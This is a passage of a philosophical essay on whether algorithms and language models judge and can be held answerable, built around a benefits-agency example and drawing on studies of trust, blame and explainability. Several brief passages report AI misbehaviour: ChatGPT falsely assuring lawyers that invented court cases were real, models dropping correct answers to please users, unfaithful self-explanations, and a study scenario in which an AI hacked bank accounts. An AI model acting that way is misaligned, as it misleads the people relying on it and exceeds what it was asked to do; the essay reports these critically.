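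The supplement also reports an experiment in which 300 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them for a job. They trusted the recruiter's decision more, by about 1.2 points out of 7. Their sense of understanding statistically accounted for 0.44 of those points. Even if understanding produces trust rather than the reverse, more than half of the gap must have some other source.

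### Is projection a fair guide?

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that it may be impractical, and perhaps harmful to society, to hold opaque but more accurate algorithms to a higher standard than people whom we only imagine we understand. The science journalist Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, objects that the claim of greater accuracy needs evidence in each field where algorithms make decisions. She also points out that people may trust judges because becoming one takes years of competition, which suggests sound judgement even in someone who never explains it.

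People who discover that they do not know how judges assess risk might stop worrying about the algorithm, or they might start worrying about judges. The second reaction is at least as likely, since people already want explanations from human decision-makers. The illusion of understanding judges explains why people hold machines to a higher standard, but it does not show which standard is right.

A more favourable reading is that projection works because human minds really are alike, as Hill argues about the hidden part of human thinking. The warehouse worker might guess that sounding cheerful on the telephone had counted against her, because it might have swayed her too if she had been deciding. Bonezzi and colleagues mention a similar case, in which someone expects a recruiter to favour people of the same gender because he is inclined to do so himself. They treat this as a possible error,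 but the suspicion may well be correct.

Some machine mistakes seem alien to the people who encounter them. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, one participant contrasted mixing up a time zone with making up an entire article, and another described "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make". People who find an error this strange are unlikely to anticipate it by imagining themselves in the machine's place.

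But projection can make people feel that they understand someone when they have almost no basis for it. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* reports that Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Chinese, even after learning that the Americans knew no Chinese. The Americans also thought they had understood far more than they had. The experiment concerns speech, not decisions, but it gives a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence of understanding.

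When we judge other people by projecting from ourselves, we also carry over our mistakes about ourselves, such as the shoppers' failure to notice that the stockings' position affected their choice. The similarity between human minds therefore gives people some reason to feel that they understand officials better than models, but they are probably surer of this than they should be.

An experiment could measure how much of that confidence is warranted. Participants would read real benefit files, predict what particular officers and a particular model decided, and say how sure they were. If they predicted the officers better, and by about as much as they expected, projection would be reasonably reliable. *The Human Black-Box* gave participants no actual decisions to predict, so it measured what people expect and when they trust, but not whether they are right.

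### How much explanation people want

A brief explanation is enough to make people feel that they understand a machine. Cadario and colleagues ran Google advertisements for an app that checks moles for signs of cancer. One version also said that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. The ads were shown about 14,000 times in total, and people clicked on the version with the explanation 6.4 per cent of the time and on the one without it 3.3 per cent of the time.

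Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm, and that this can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. The benefits agency could reassure claimants with a link headed "How we decide" that hardly anyone opens. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a study in which non-experts deferred to a language model's diagnostic help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. People's distrust of machines evidently varies, and it can disappear when it would be useful.

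People say they want explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants on how important people think it is that an AI system can be explained in non-technical terms, even if it performs accurately. Samples chosen to match the American and British populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. Participants cared a great deal about explanations for parole decisions and much less about explanations for software that sorts photographs. They also cared more when the stakes were higher or the system was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. It made no detectable difference whether the system made the decision or only advised a person.

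The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the effect of the stakes was tiny.

Nussberger and colleagues infer that people put accuracy first, but people leaned toward it by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A system that is "not at all accurate" would be useless however explainable it was, so it is surprising that people did not move the slider much further toward accuracy. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which the researchers admit may have made it more attractive. They asked only about AI, so the results cannot show whether people would accept the same trade-off from a human official.

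*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, which asked citizens' juries to weigh the two, suggests that people may value explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere. Jurors who favoured explanations said that explanations help people improve their future prospects and help humans find bias in a system.

### Whom people blame

Studies that compare blame for humans and machines conflict. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) mentions earlier work in which people blamed human and AI decision-makers about equally for bail decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of driving. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members erred. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

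Part of the difficulty is that the human and the machine often do different things. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user told an AI system to generate money and the system hacked bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the outcome, with average ratings of 67.9 and 38.1. But the AI had committed the theft in response to a fairly innocent request. A human assistant who robbed a bank on the same instruction would probably also get most of the blame.

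People who judge an AI harshly may also blame the humans around it. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) also criticised the person using the system for giving poor instructions or failing to switch it off, and some blamed the programmer. Many participants in *Who's Sorry Now* thought the code, the developers or the company might be responsible.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the law cannot recognise it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which a swindler cloned a voice from a woman's TikTok videos. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide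 the fault again among the other three.

Suppose a juror assigned 50 per cent of the fault to the company, 20 to the user, 20 to the AI and 10 to the victim, who lost 100,000 dollars. Under a common American rule, a court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the compensation. If the juror moves the AI's 20 per cent to the company, the victim can recover 90,000 dollars. If half of it goes to the victim, she can recover only 80,000. In the experiment, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. That range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but blaming an AI can evidently reduce the compensation of the person it harmed.

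Claiming that an algorithm is complex can protect the people in charge. Nussberger and colleagues recall that during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for giving administrators vaccines before frontline health workers. The algorithm turned out to be a fairly simple formula that somebody had written by hand.

Lima and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI system's decision keeps attention on the humans responsible. In the first of their three studies, which had 1,153 participants altogether, simple explanations did not change anyone's share of the blame. An explanation that revealed discrimination, for instance by race or gender, increased the blame for developers and users but not for the machine.

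Across the three studies, how much people blamed the AI depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The fairness of the decision and the harm it did had little or no effect. People who thought a machine could sensibly be blamed blamed the AI as much as the humans, while the rest did not blame it. Surveys can measure how many people hold each view, but which view is right depends on what a machine would need to be an appropriate target of blame.

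## Whether judging requires a first-person standpoint

Some people think it makes no sense to blame a machine because a machine has no point of view of its own. They would say that the benefits officer judges the warehouse worker's claim, whereas the model only produces text that reads like a judgement. If they are right, people and models differ in kind, because explaining every number in the model would not give it a point of view. But philosophers use "first-person standpoint" to mean at least three things, and the evidence for and against each is different.

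### Three things called a standpoint

People who say that judging requires a first-person standpoint sometimes mean that it requires conscious experience. There is something it is like for the officer to read a sad file, and perhaps there is nothing it is like to be the model. Sometimes they mean knowledge of one's own states, as when the officer notices that she is bored or distrusts the claimant. And sometimes they mean the stance of someone making up her mind. When the officer asks whether the claimant is fit to work, she is trying to settle the question, and her conclusion becomes her view.

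*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse 2026) criticizes research on machine consciousness for concentrating on experience and neglecting making up one's mind. The talk *AI, Consciousness, and Moral Disorientation*, based on the paper, treats self-monitoring as a separate capacity and compares someone who merely monitors her own mind to a projectionist watching a film.

A being can have experiences, self-knowledge or the ability to weigh reasons without having all three. In one of Rousse's examples, a cat has learned to expect food at the sound of a tin opener. It has experiences, but it cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming. A language model that sometimes detects a concept injected into its activations has a little self-knowledge, whether or not it experiences anything. Rousse also takes seriously a suggestion by Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter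 Railton that a system might one day weigh reasons and answer for its claims without having any experiences.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) holds that a true subject must have "first-person epistemic authority", the ability to describe its own mental states accurately without relying on observation. Defined this way, it is self-knowledge, and evidence of it can easily be mistaken for evidence of the ability to change one's mind. An officer could describe her prejudices perfectly and still be unable to change her mind about a single claimant. A model that passed every test of introspection might likewise be unable to revise its judgments.

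### Making up one's mind

Philosophers most interested in how people make up their minds often start with Immanuel Kant, who wrote that "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations". On Rousse's reading, Kant was explaining how someone can form beliefs about the world instead of just undergoing one experience after another. Suppose one clerk reads the doctor's letter, another looks at the scan and a third takes the claimant's call, and the three never speak. Between them they have all the evidence, but nobody can notice that the scan contradicts the letter until someone brings the evidence together and asks what it shows.

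A model that processes the whole file at once does something similar to bringing the pieces together, so Kant must have had more than that in mind. Whoever brings the pieces together must also be able to stand behind the conclusion. Kant's phrase "must be able to" does not require constant reflection. An experienced officer can get through routine files without deliberating, as long as she can stop and reconsider when a claimant challenges her.

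Richard Moran, whose account Rousse adopts, starts from how people answer questions about their own beliefs. If a colleague asks the officer whether she believes the claimant can work, she will normally think about the claimant's spine and the demands of warehouse jobs. She answers "do I believe it?" by considering whether it is true. Moran calls belief "transparent" in this sense, which is unrelated to the transparency of agencies or models. When she states a belief she has settled this way, she avows it.

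People can report some of their beliefs but cannot avow them. Suppose the officer learns from the agency's statistics that she refuses claimants with foreign names more often, although she sincerely rejects the idea that they are less honest. She can report this bias as a fact about herself, much as a psychologist would, but she cannot avow it. Rousse draws a similar contrast between predicting one's own behaviour, as when someone warns "I'm going to lose my temper", and committing oneself to an action, as when someone promises to attend a hearing.

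The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl makes a stronger claim, that judgement is self-conscious. In an earlier book, he wrote that knowing in the first person that I believe something "is the same reality as my believing it". He rejects the idea that the officer has two mental states, a judgement that the claimant can work and a further belief that she has made it. If she had two, we could ask whether simpler creatures have the first without the second. Jesse Mulder, in his introduction to Conant and Mulder's collection *Reading Rödl* (2024), writes that readers trained in contemporary English-language philosophy are likely to misunderstand Rödl in this way.

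If Rödl is right, nobody could turn a model's output into a judgement by adding a component that monitors the output and records "I have judged that the claimant can work". But his view is hard to use as a test. As Mulder explains, Rödl's later work is meant to spell out what anyone who makes a judgement already knows in making it. Rödl does not treat judgement there as one kind of mental state among others, or as a special feature of one class of beings. His account may help someone who judges to understand what she is doing, but it does not tell her how to find out whether something else judges too.

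### Measured by a norm or bound by it

Together, these ideas support an argument that models do not judge:

1. To judge is to hold oneself to a norm of judgement, a standard such as truth, evidence or impartiality by which a judgement counts as correct or mistaken.
2. Only something that can make up its own mind can hold itself to a norm.
3. A model cannot make up its own mind.
4. So a model does not judge. People can assess its output by norms, but those norms do not bind the model.

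Something can be measured by a norm without being bound by it. Suppose a thermometer on the agency's wall shows 30 degrees when the room is at 20. The reading is wrong, and anybody with a better thermometer can prove it. But the thermometer has not neglected a duty, and nobody would ask it to retract the reading. The standard of accuracy belongs to the people who need accurate thermometers.

Suppose a neighbour tells the tribunal that she saw the claimant carrying a ladder, when she actually saw the claimant's sister. She is wrong too, but once she learns of her mistake, she ought to withdraw what she said, and if she refuses, she is at fault in a new way. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) draws the same contrast between a witness and a courtroom recording. Both might produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but we can assess the recording only for accuracy, whereas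 the witness also has obligations that she can keep or break.

A model is harder to classify than a thermometer because it can produce an apology and a corrected letter when somebody points out a mistake. But it can also produce assurances that it has no basis for. Sarma describes *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case from 2023 in which lawyers submitted a brief that cited non-existent decisions generated by ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT about the cases, and it had answered that they were real. A human researcher who gave that assurance without checking would have failed in a duty to the lawyers. If the argument is sound, ChatGPT's answer was false but breached no duty, because ChatGPT had none. Likewise, when the agency's model generates the words "insufficient medical evidence", nobody has claimed that the evidence is insufficient until an officer or the agency adopts the letter.

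Someone could use "judge" more loosely, so that a model that sorts claims counts as judging them. The argument would still hold, because we would need another word for what the neighbour does and the thermometer does not.

### When the reasons are invented

The most serious objection comes from the experiments on people. The shoppers who praised the stockings believed they were judging quality, but the position of the stockings had influenced them. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. If we seem to weigh reasons from a first-person standpoint but mostly invent them afterwards, having that standpoint looks like a poor way to distinguish people from machines.

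Defenders of the first-person standpoint can reply that people are still bound by a commitment when they are wrong about why they made it. A man might promise to lend his brother money, thinking he did so out of love when he really did so because he had been drinking. He still owes his brother the loan. Similarly, an officer who writes "insufficient medical evidence" has claimed that the evidence is insufficient, and whether that is true depends on the file, not on her brain. If the file changes, she has to reconsider her claim, whatever led her to write it.

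Peters argued that people tend to live up to the reasons they give. This reply does not depend on that tendency, because the officer ought to reconsider even if she tends not to. It also fits Moran's account, in which the officer avows a belief by thinking about the claimant's spine and so does not have to know how the belief arose.

The reply has limits, however. If the officer says "I refused because the evidence was insufficient", she is claiming both that it was insufficient and that this is why she refused. Her commitment gives the claimant a way to challenge the first claim but no reason to believe the second. A claimant who suspects that her foreign name was the real reason wants to know whether the second claim is true.

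The reply also fails if reasons never make any difference. If an officer found a new excuse each time a claimant answered the last one, and no argument had ever changed her decisions, we could still say that she *ought* to reconsider, but it would be odd to say that she holds herself to a norm. Defenders therefore need some evidence that considering a question can change what people think and do. One study provides some, because people choosing between rental homes reported fairly accurately how much each feature had counted for them. But if most of the officer's decisions were like her bias against foreign names, which persists although she rejects it, her avowals would govern very little of what she does.

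The reply is also hard to use against machines. If the officer can be committed to a claim while being wrong about what caused it, then a model's mistakes about causes do not show that it lacks commitments. Claude made the same sort of mistake as the officer when it described carrying the 1 but had added the numbers another way. The many experiments on unfaithful explanations therefore give little support to the third premise, that a model cannot make up its mind.

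### What current models lack

Rousse looks for the first-person standpoint in three features of making up one's mind. *Agency* is the power to form and change one's own beliefs and intentions. *Normativity* means that in forming a belief one aims at truth and is then obliged to revise the belief if it proves false. *Unity* means that a single subject brings the evidence together and remains to answer for the conclusion. Rousse derives four requirements for an artificial system from these features.

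To judge, a machine would have to keep track of its assertions as positions it may later have to defend or withdraw. It would have to detect conflicts among those positions, and between them and new evidence. It would need a drive to resolve the conflicts by getting things right, because otherwise it might smooth over a contradiction in whichever direction was statistically convenient. And it would have to revise a position because something it encountered showed that the position was wrong, and the change would have to last beyond the conversation.

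Rousse thinks current language models clearly fail. They often change their answers as soon as a user objects, even when the first answer was correct and the objection is baseless. Developers have encouraged this by rewarding models for answers that people like. A model's positions do not normally outlast the conversation, and developers can retrain it, restore an earlier version, or run thousands of copies at once, so it is unclear which continuing subject would be bound by a promise one copy made.

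This evidence varies in strength. An officer who gives in to every angry caller has weak commitments, but we would not say that she is incapable of having any. A developer could also train a model to keep its position more often. Memory is partly a matter of engineering too, since the agency could store every reason its model has given and make the model consult them before each new decision. That record would not in itself be a set of commitments, but then whatever the model still lacked would be something other than memory.

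A model that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" may only be producing a sentence that suits the conversation. Rousse calls this causal updating and contrasts it with normative revision, in which someone withdraws a claim because the world has shown it to be false. The contrast is real, but it is hard to apply. When the officer reads the specialist's report and changes her mind, something in her brain causes the change, but she may still have changed her mind for a good reason. To deny that a model can also revise a claim for a good reason, Rousse needs more than the fact that inputs caused its new output.

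The required drive towards truth raises a different problem. Rousse uses the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase "giving a damn" about what is so to describe answerability. Rousse also holds that a system without experience could not give a damn, because it would have nothing at stake. If both are true, a system without experience cannot fully answer for its claims, and having experiences and making up one's mind are less separate than they first seemed.

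Rousse presents the four requirements as targets for designers and does not claim that machines could never meet them. The difference between people and current models would then be one of kind only in the sense that no amount of transparency would remove it. Making a model easier to read would not give it commitments, but a new design might.

### Does optimisation rule out commitment?

Sarma tries to show that no such improvement is possible for models trained as most chatbots have been. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a single score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Sarma argues that a system built this way can follow rules but cannot respond to norms.

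Sarma argues that a system can respond to a norm only if it can treat some limits as impossible to trade away for other benefits, and can stop when it is about to cross one. But training combines accuracy, politeness and everything else into one score, so a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. And a system that always selects the highest-scoring option never really stops, because it only moves on to the next-best option. Sarma concludes that the obstacle is inherent in optimisation, and that larger models will only become better at imitating judgement.

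The argument is weakest where it infers what the model does from how developers trained it. Sarma's proof covers systems in which maximising an objective determines every internal step. The score shaped the model's parameters during training, but when the agency later runs the model on the warehouse worker's file, the model ordinarily does not use the reward model or calculate a score. It uses whatever procedures training produced, and researchers have to examine the model to find out what those are. It may well select the most likely next piece of text, but that describes only how the program chooses an output from the probabilities, not how the model computed them.

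Sarma accepts a similar point about people. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it produced creatures with particular habits and capacities that now work in their own way, not creatures that calculate how to have the most descendants. Sarma uses this to explain how people can respond to norms even though an optimising process made them. If evolution could produce an officer who holds herself to the truth, it takes a further argument to show that training could never produce a model that does.

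The claim about trading also needs qualifying. In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points and a satisfied user 10, and the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as this brings 101 points of satisfaction. But if satisfaction can never bring more than 10 points, the system will never give an answer that is certain to be false, because it would lose 100 points to gain at most 10. It will still trade accuracy for satisfaction when it is unsure. An answer with a probability *p* of being false loses 100*p* points on average, so the system would accept any risk below 10 per cent to gain the full 10 points. An officer who has to decide forty claims a day also accepts some risk of error to get through them, and we do not infer that the norm of truth fails to bind her.

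Sarma could answer that a limit the system never crosses is still only a strong preference unless something outside the maximising process enforces it. That outside mechanism must interrupt the system without reasoning, because a monitor that reasoned might have the same fault it was meant to detect and would need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. Sarma's examples are a hand that jerks back from a hot stove and a timer that resets a computer when its program hangs.

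Neither is much like a witness. The neighbour withdraws her testimony because she reasons that she saw the wrong woman, whereas a hand that leaves the stove has not corrected a mistake about anything. Sarma also grants that outside observation can show that the required mechanism is absent but can never prove that it is present. By that standard, the tribunal could not establish that the officer has it either.

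### Inferring a standpoint from conduct

Other writers ask what a system would have to do, and are less concerned with how it works inside. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take their standard from John Rawls, who held that a full member of society needs two capacities. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, a view of what would make one's own life go well. The other is a sense of justice, the ability to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them.

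Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find "no conceptual bar" to an AI system's having a sense of justice without feeling anything, although this last requirement seems to call for an inner life. Two officers might treat every claimant fairly, one because she believes in fairness and the other because her supervisor is watching. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account, they differ in what they would do if circumstances changed, since the second would stop being fair if the supervisor left. Rawls wanted citizens who would stay committed to justice even when it no longer served their interests, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such robustness does not require consciousness.

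Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that we should not demand proof of pure motives from machines when we cannot supply it ourselves. Kant thought that nobody can be certain they have acted from duty. A machine's motives might even be easier to test. Researchers could place a system in a simulated vote, first in the majority and then in the minority, and see whether it applied the same principles when they no longer served its interests. They acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. They also doubt that today's systems have either capacity, or that future systems will acquire them unless developers set out to build them.

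Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a persuasive case against anyone who thinks that norms can bind only conscious beings. Their case is less decisive about making up one's mind, because robustness and commitment can each exist without the other. They mention a monitor that intercepts unacceptable actions as one mechanism that might make a system robust. Such a monitor could block every unfair letter for a century without being bound by fairness. They would reply that the system must also understand and apply the principles, which a simple filter does not. The reverse case is harder for them, because an officer who becomes unfair whenever she has a headache is not robust, yet we criticise her because fairness still binds her.

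Mossakowski and Grass use the same Kantian distinction to assess current models. They think models act in accordance with duty but not for its sake, because training has taught them to conform to norms they do not understand. By "not understand" they mean that the models could not produce similar norms themselves. That conclusion seems hasty, since a chatbot will readily draft a code of conduct for a benefits office, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar credit the best models with explaining moral theories at the level of a graduate examination. A better test would be whether the model's own conduct changes when it accepts an objection to the code.

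Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that a system would have ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu argues from a change in how people talk about game-playing systems. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers explained its success by massive calculation and human-written rules, and few credited it with insight. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo later found moves in the board game Go that professionals began to study and copy, and insight became the natural explanation. Lu suggests that, in the same way, we may one day best explain a system's moral conduct by supposing that it has principles of its own.

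The AlphaGo analogy helps to show how conduct could count as evidence, but AlphaGo found new ways to reach a goal that its designers had fixed, and the results of its games showed that the new moves were good. Suppose the benefits model began to favour claimants who live alone, citing a principle that nobody had taught it. The agency would have no score to show whether this was a moral insight or a malfunction. Its staff would have to argue about the principle, and it would matter a great deal whether the model could take part in the argument and change its judgement in response.

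Conduct is our only evidence about other people too, so a critic cannot dismiss it altogether. But it is weaker evidence for language models, because they learned from an enormous amount of text by people who were judging, apologising and changing their minds. We would expect a model to imitate these activities well whether or not it was doing any of them. Lu does not think current models meet the three conditions, and leaves open whether moral responsibility also requires consciousness.

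### The case of legal judgement

In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) suggests that AI may never fully replace judges and lawyers, even if it becomes better than people at describing the law and predicting how courts will apply it. He argues that legal practice requires moral judgement, which in turn requires a first-person perspective that AI may be unable to attain.

He makes a good case for the first step by showing that many rival theories of law accept it. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge must ask how well an interpretation fits the existing sources of law and how well it can be justified morally. Legal positivists such as Joseph Raz and Scott Shapiro deny that moral truths determine what the law is, but they agree that judges may need moral judgement to apply it, for instance when a rule depends on whether someone acted unreasonably. The benefits rules might waive the specialist's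 report if the claimant had a reasonable excuse for not providing it. Somebody then has to decide whether it was reasonable for a woman in constant pain to refuse a four-hour journey to the clinic.

For the second step, Davis argues that science cannot discover values in the physical world, so someone with a point of view has to supply them. Designers can give an AI system general principles, or examples of good decisions in which to find a pattern, but either way its ultimate aims come from people. This is true of current systems, but children also get principles and examples from adults, and we expect them to become able to criticise both. Davis argues more convincingly that new circumstances may call for moral judgements that no past example contains, and a system that only continues old patterns will then need people to guide it.

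The third step is the weakest. Davis argues that the best scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the unified self seem to leave out what it is like to make a decision, and that AI is a product of science. He conflates experience with making up one's mind, so even if he is right about one, he may be wrong about the other. Scientists also study the officer's brain. If their description of it leaves out her deciding, yet she does decide, then a description of a model that leaves out deciding does not show that the model cannot decide. Davis is careful to offer only the beginnings of an argument, but for this step he would need a reason to treat brains and computers differently.

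He also reports Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's argument that in a democracy, those who judge others under the law should be subject to it themselves, so that a judge can imagine being in the defendant's position. This requirement does not depend on what goes on inside a machine. A model might weigh reasons as well as any judge and still fail to meet it, if the model is not subject to the law as the people it judges are.

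## Whether others can make a system answerable

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement concerns a judge's position among other people, whatever goes on in her head. Some philosophers think being bound by a norm always depends on such a position. On their view, the benefits officer is answerable for what she writes because other people treat her as answerable, and she treats them the same way. We would then have to study how people treat the model, as well as how it works, to find out whether it could be answerable.

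### Keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has developed this view in detail. He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score on the others. The score records commitments, which are claims someone has made and may have to defend, and entitlements, which are claims they have good enough reason to make. Someone who guesses has a commitment without an entitlement. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom holds that a speech act's significance lies in how it changes the commitments and entitlements people attribute and acknowledge.

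One claim can change several entries in the score. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains this with Brandom's examples. Anyone who says a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal, even if she has never thought about it. Anyone who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to say that a storm is likely, but a rising barometer may cancel that entitlement. Some claims exclude each other, so a person committed to one cannot be entitled to the other.

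Suppose the warehouse worker posted a specialist's report in May, and the officer, who has not seen it, writes in June that the medical evidence is insufficient. This commits her to the claim and to what follows from it, for instance that another file with the same gap would also be insufficient. By her own score she is entitled to the claim, because the file contains only a letter from the family doctor. The worker, who knows that the report has arrived, scores her as committed but not entitled, and sends a copy with proof of delivery. The officer now has to give a new reason, such as that the report covers the wrong condition, or withdraw the refusal. If she does neither, a tribunal may overturn her decision and her colleagues may stop relying on what she says.

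On this account, the claim binds the officer because others may demand reasons for it, so it binds her even if something else led her to refuse. Defenders of the first-person standpoint also hold that it binds her in that case.

The people keeping score can also be challenged. *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning* quotes Brandom's remark that anyone who takes others to be committed by doing so takes on commitments about how to assess them. If the tribunal holds this officer to her rule about specialists' reports, it has to hold the next officer to the same rule or explain the difference.

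It is unclear whether Brandom's concept of commitment can explain answerability. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom claims they are, and doubts that commitment is a normative concept at all. If a figure is rectangular, it follows that it is polygonal, whether or not anyone owes anyone an explanation. If commitment only records what follows from a claim, a spreadsheet could keep track of it, and Brandom would still have to explain why the officer *ought* to answer the claimant.

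People also cannot make something answerable just by treating it that way. Medieval courts tried and hanged pigs for killing children, but the pigs could not give a reason or take one back. On Brandom's view, a system must therefore still be able to keep track of claims, answer challenges and challenge others in order to be answerable. None of these abilities is obviously a kind of experience.

### When only people keep score

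Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's account to argue that language models are outside the game of giving and asking for reasons. People score a model's outputs, but the model does not keep score of anyone. Fenoglio describes this asymmetry with three conditions: only an output's recipients enforce standards of correctness on it, only people bear commitments and accountability, and an output has no standing until people take it up. For example, a refusal letter that nobody reads has no standing, and one that an officer reads and throws away counts only as a rejected move.

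Fenoglio infers that a model's false statement is not the model's mistake, because the model never made a commitment that could fail. Similarly, when a model detects a concept that researchers have injected into its activations, this shows something about what causes its reports, but not that the reports are commitments open to challenge. According to Fenoglio, the three conditions hold however capable models become, although better models make it more tempting to forget them.

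Part of this follows from Brandom's account. If commitment is a position in a practice, then fluency, memory and accurate self-reports cannot create it by themselves, just as a brilliant law graduate isn't a judge until somebody appoints her. But this doesn't rule out people giving a model that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so, and rules out only that a machine could acquire the standing "from its own side". So no improvement in the model would remove the asymmetry, but a change in the practice around it might.

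The conditions also differ in what they show. That only people bear accountability is a fact about present law and employment. The condition about uptake applies to people too, since an officer's unread letter changes nobody's score except perhaps her own. The remaining claim is that a model keeps no score. On Brandom's account, keeping score requires being open to assessment as well as recording who said what. But researchers can test whether a particular system can detect that a claimant has contradicted herself, or that its own last two letters conflict.

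Other philosophers who start from Brandom have reached different conclusions. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system can belong to the community of those who play the game of giving and asking for reasons if it can play that game too, and that the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, thinks that current models only conform to patterns that look like rules. The two views are compatible because Sambrotta's claim is about present systems.

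Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* proposes a useful test based on Brandom. A speaker who gives a reason can lose her entitlement to it by saying something incompatible with it, and she is then bound by how she repairs or withdraws what she said. Muhammad applies the test to one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A single answer provides little evidence, because the test concerns what a speaker does after someone objects.

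A different argument for excluding models draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she is sincere. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot cannot properly make any of these claims because it has no experience of the world with which to check facts, no social relationships as a peer, and no inner states to be sincere about. Monti grants that people often explain themselves badly, but argues that they are not structurally incapable of explaining themselves.

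Monti's point about truth is less convincing in a benefits office, where the officer, like the model, knows the claimant only from the file. His point about peers is harder to dismiss, because an officer who tells a claimant that the rules require a specialist's report would have to follow the same rules if she hurt her back.

### Companies and courts

We already hold some things answerable, such as companies, even though they have no single consciousness. A tribunal can ask a company why it dismissed someone, reject the explanation and order it to pay. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that holding a company answerable can be more than a convenient way of talking about the people who work there.

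Their argument rests on a problem about voting. Suppose the rules require a panel of three officials to pay a claimant if her spine is damaged and such damage rules out work.

| Panel member | Is her spine damaged? | Would such damage rule out work? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | pay |
| Second | yes | no | refuse |
| Third | no | yes | refuse |
| Majority | yes | yes | refuse |

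Each member's views are consistent, but the panel has contradicted itself by accepting both conditions for paying and refusing to pay. If the claimant asks why, it can't give a reason that fits its own findings. To give her one, it must go against most of its members, either by paying, which two of them would refuse to do, or by giving up a finding that most of them accept. List and Pettit conclude that a group can make judgements that are not just a count of its members' opinions. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

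A court is one such group. It gives reasons in its own name, later judges may have to follow reasons they had no part in writing, and a higher court can reverse its decisions. Many legal systems also protect judges from lawsuits over their decisions. A court can therefore be thoroughly answerable while its judges bear very little liability, so the power to punish is not what makes it answerable.

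Group agents can answer for decisions without having a unified mind, which weakens the claim that a model cannot be answerable because it lacks one. However, a company has at least four things that the benefits model lacks. The first is *members who can speak for it*. When a company explains a dismissal, some person has read the complaint, understood it and decided what to say. Without such people, nobody would be left to answer. The analogy therefore does not show that a system could be answerable with no minds involved.

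A company also has assets, so a fine makes it poorer and gives its directors a reason to avoid another. A government could set up a fund in the model's name to compensate people it wrongly refuses. This would help the warehouse worker, but it would give the model no more reason to be careful with the next claim. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) makes a similar point: someone who takes a position becomes open to challenge, whereas a model has nothing at stake in its output because it has no commitment to it. The paper borrows the phrase "answerability-void argumentation" for outputs that function as reasons among people although the system that produced them cannot bear responsibility for them.

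A company also has *a continuing record*. If it makes a promise in March, it is still bound by it in June, even if all its staff have left. An agency can store every letter its model has written, but when the contractor installs a new version, the old letters bind the agency rather than the model. Finally, a company has *the power to reform itself*. After losing a case, it can rewrite its procedures or retrain its managers. The model normally depends on the contractor to change it.

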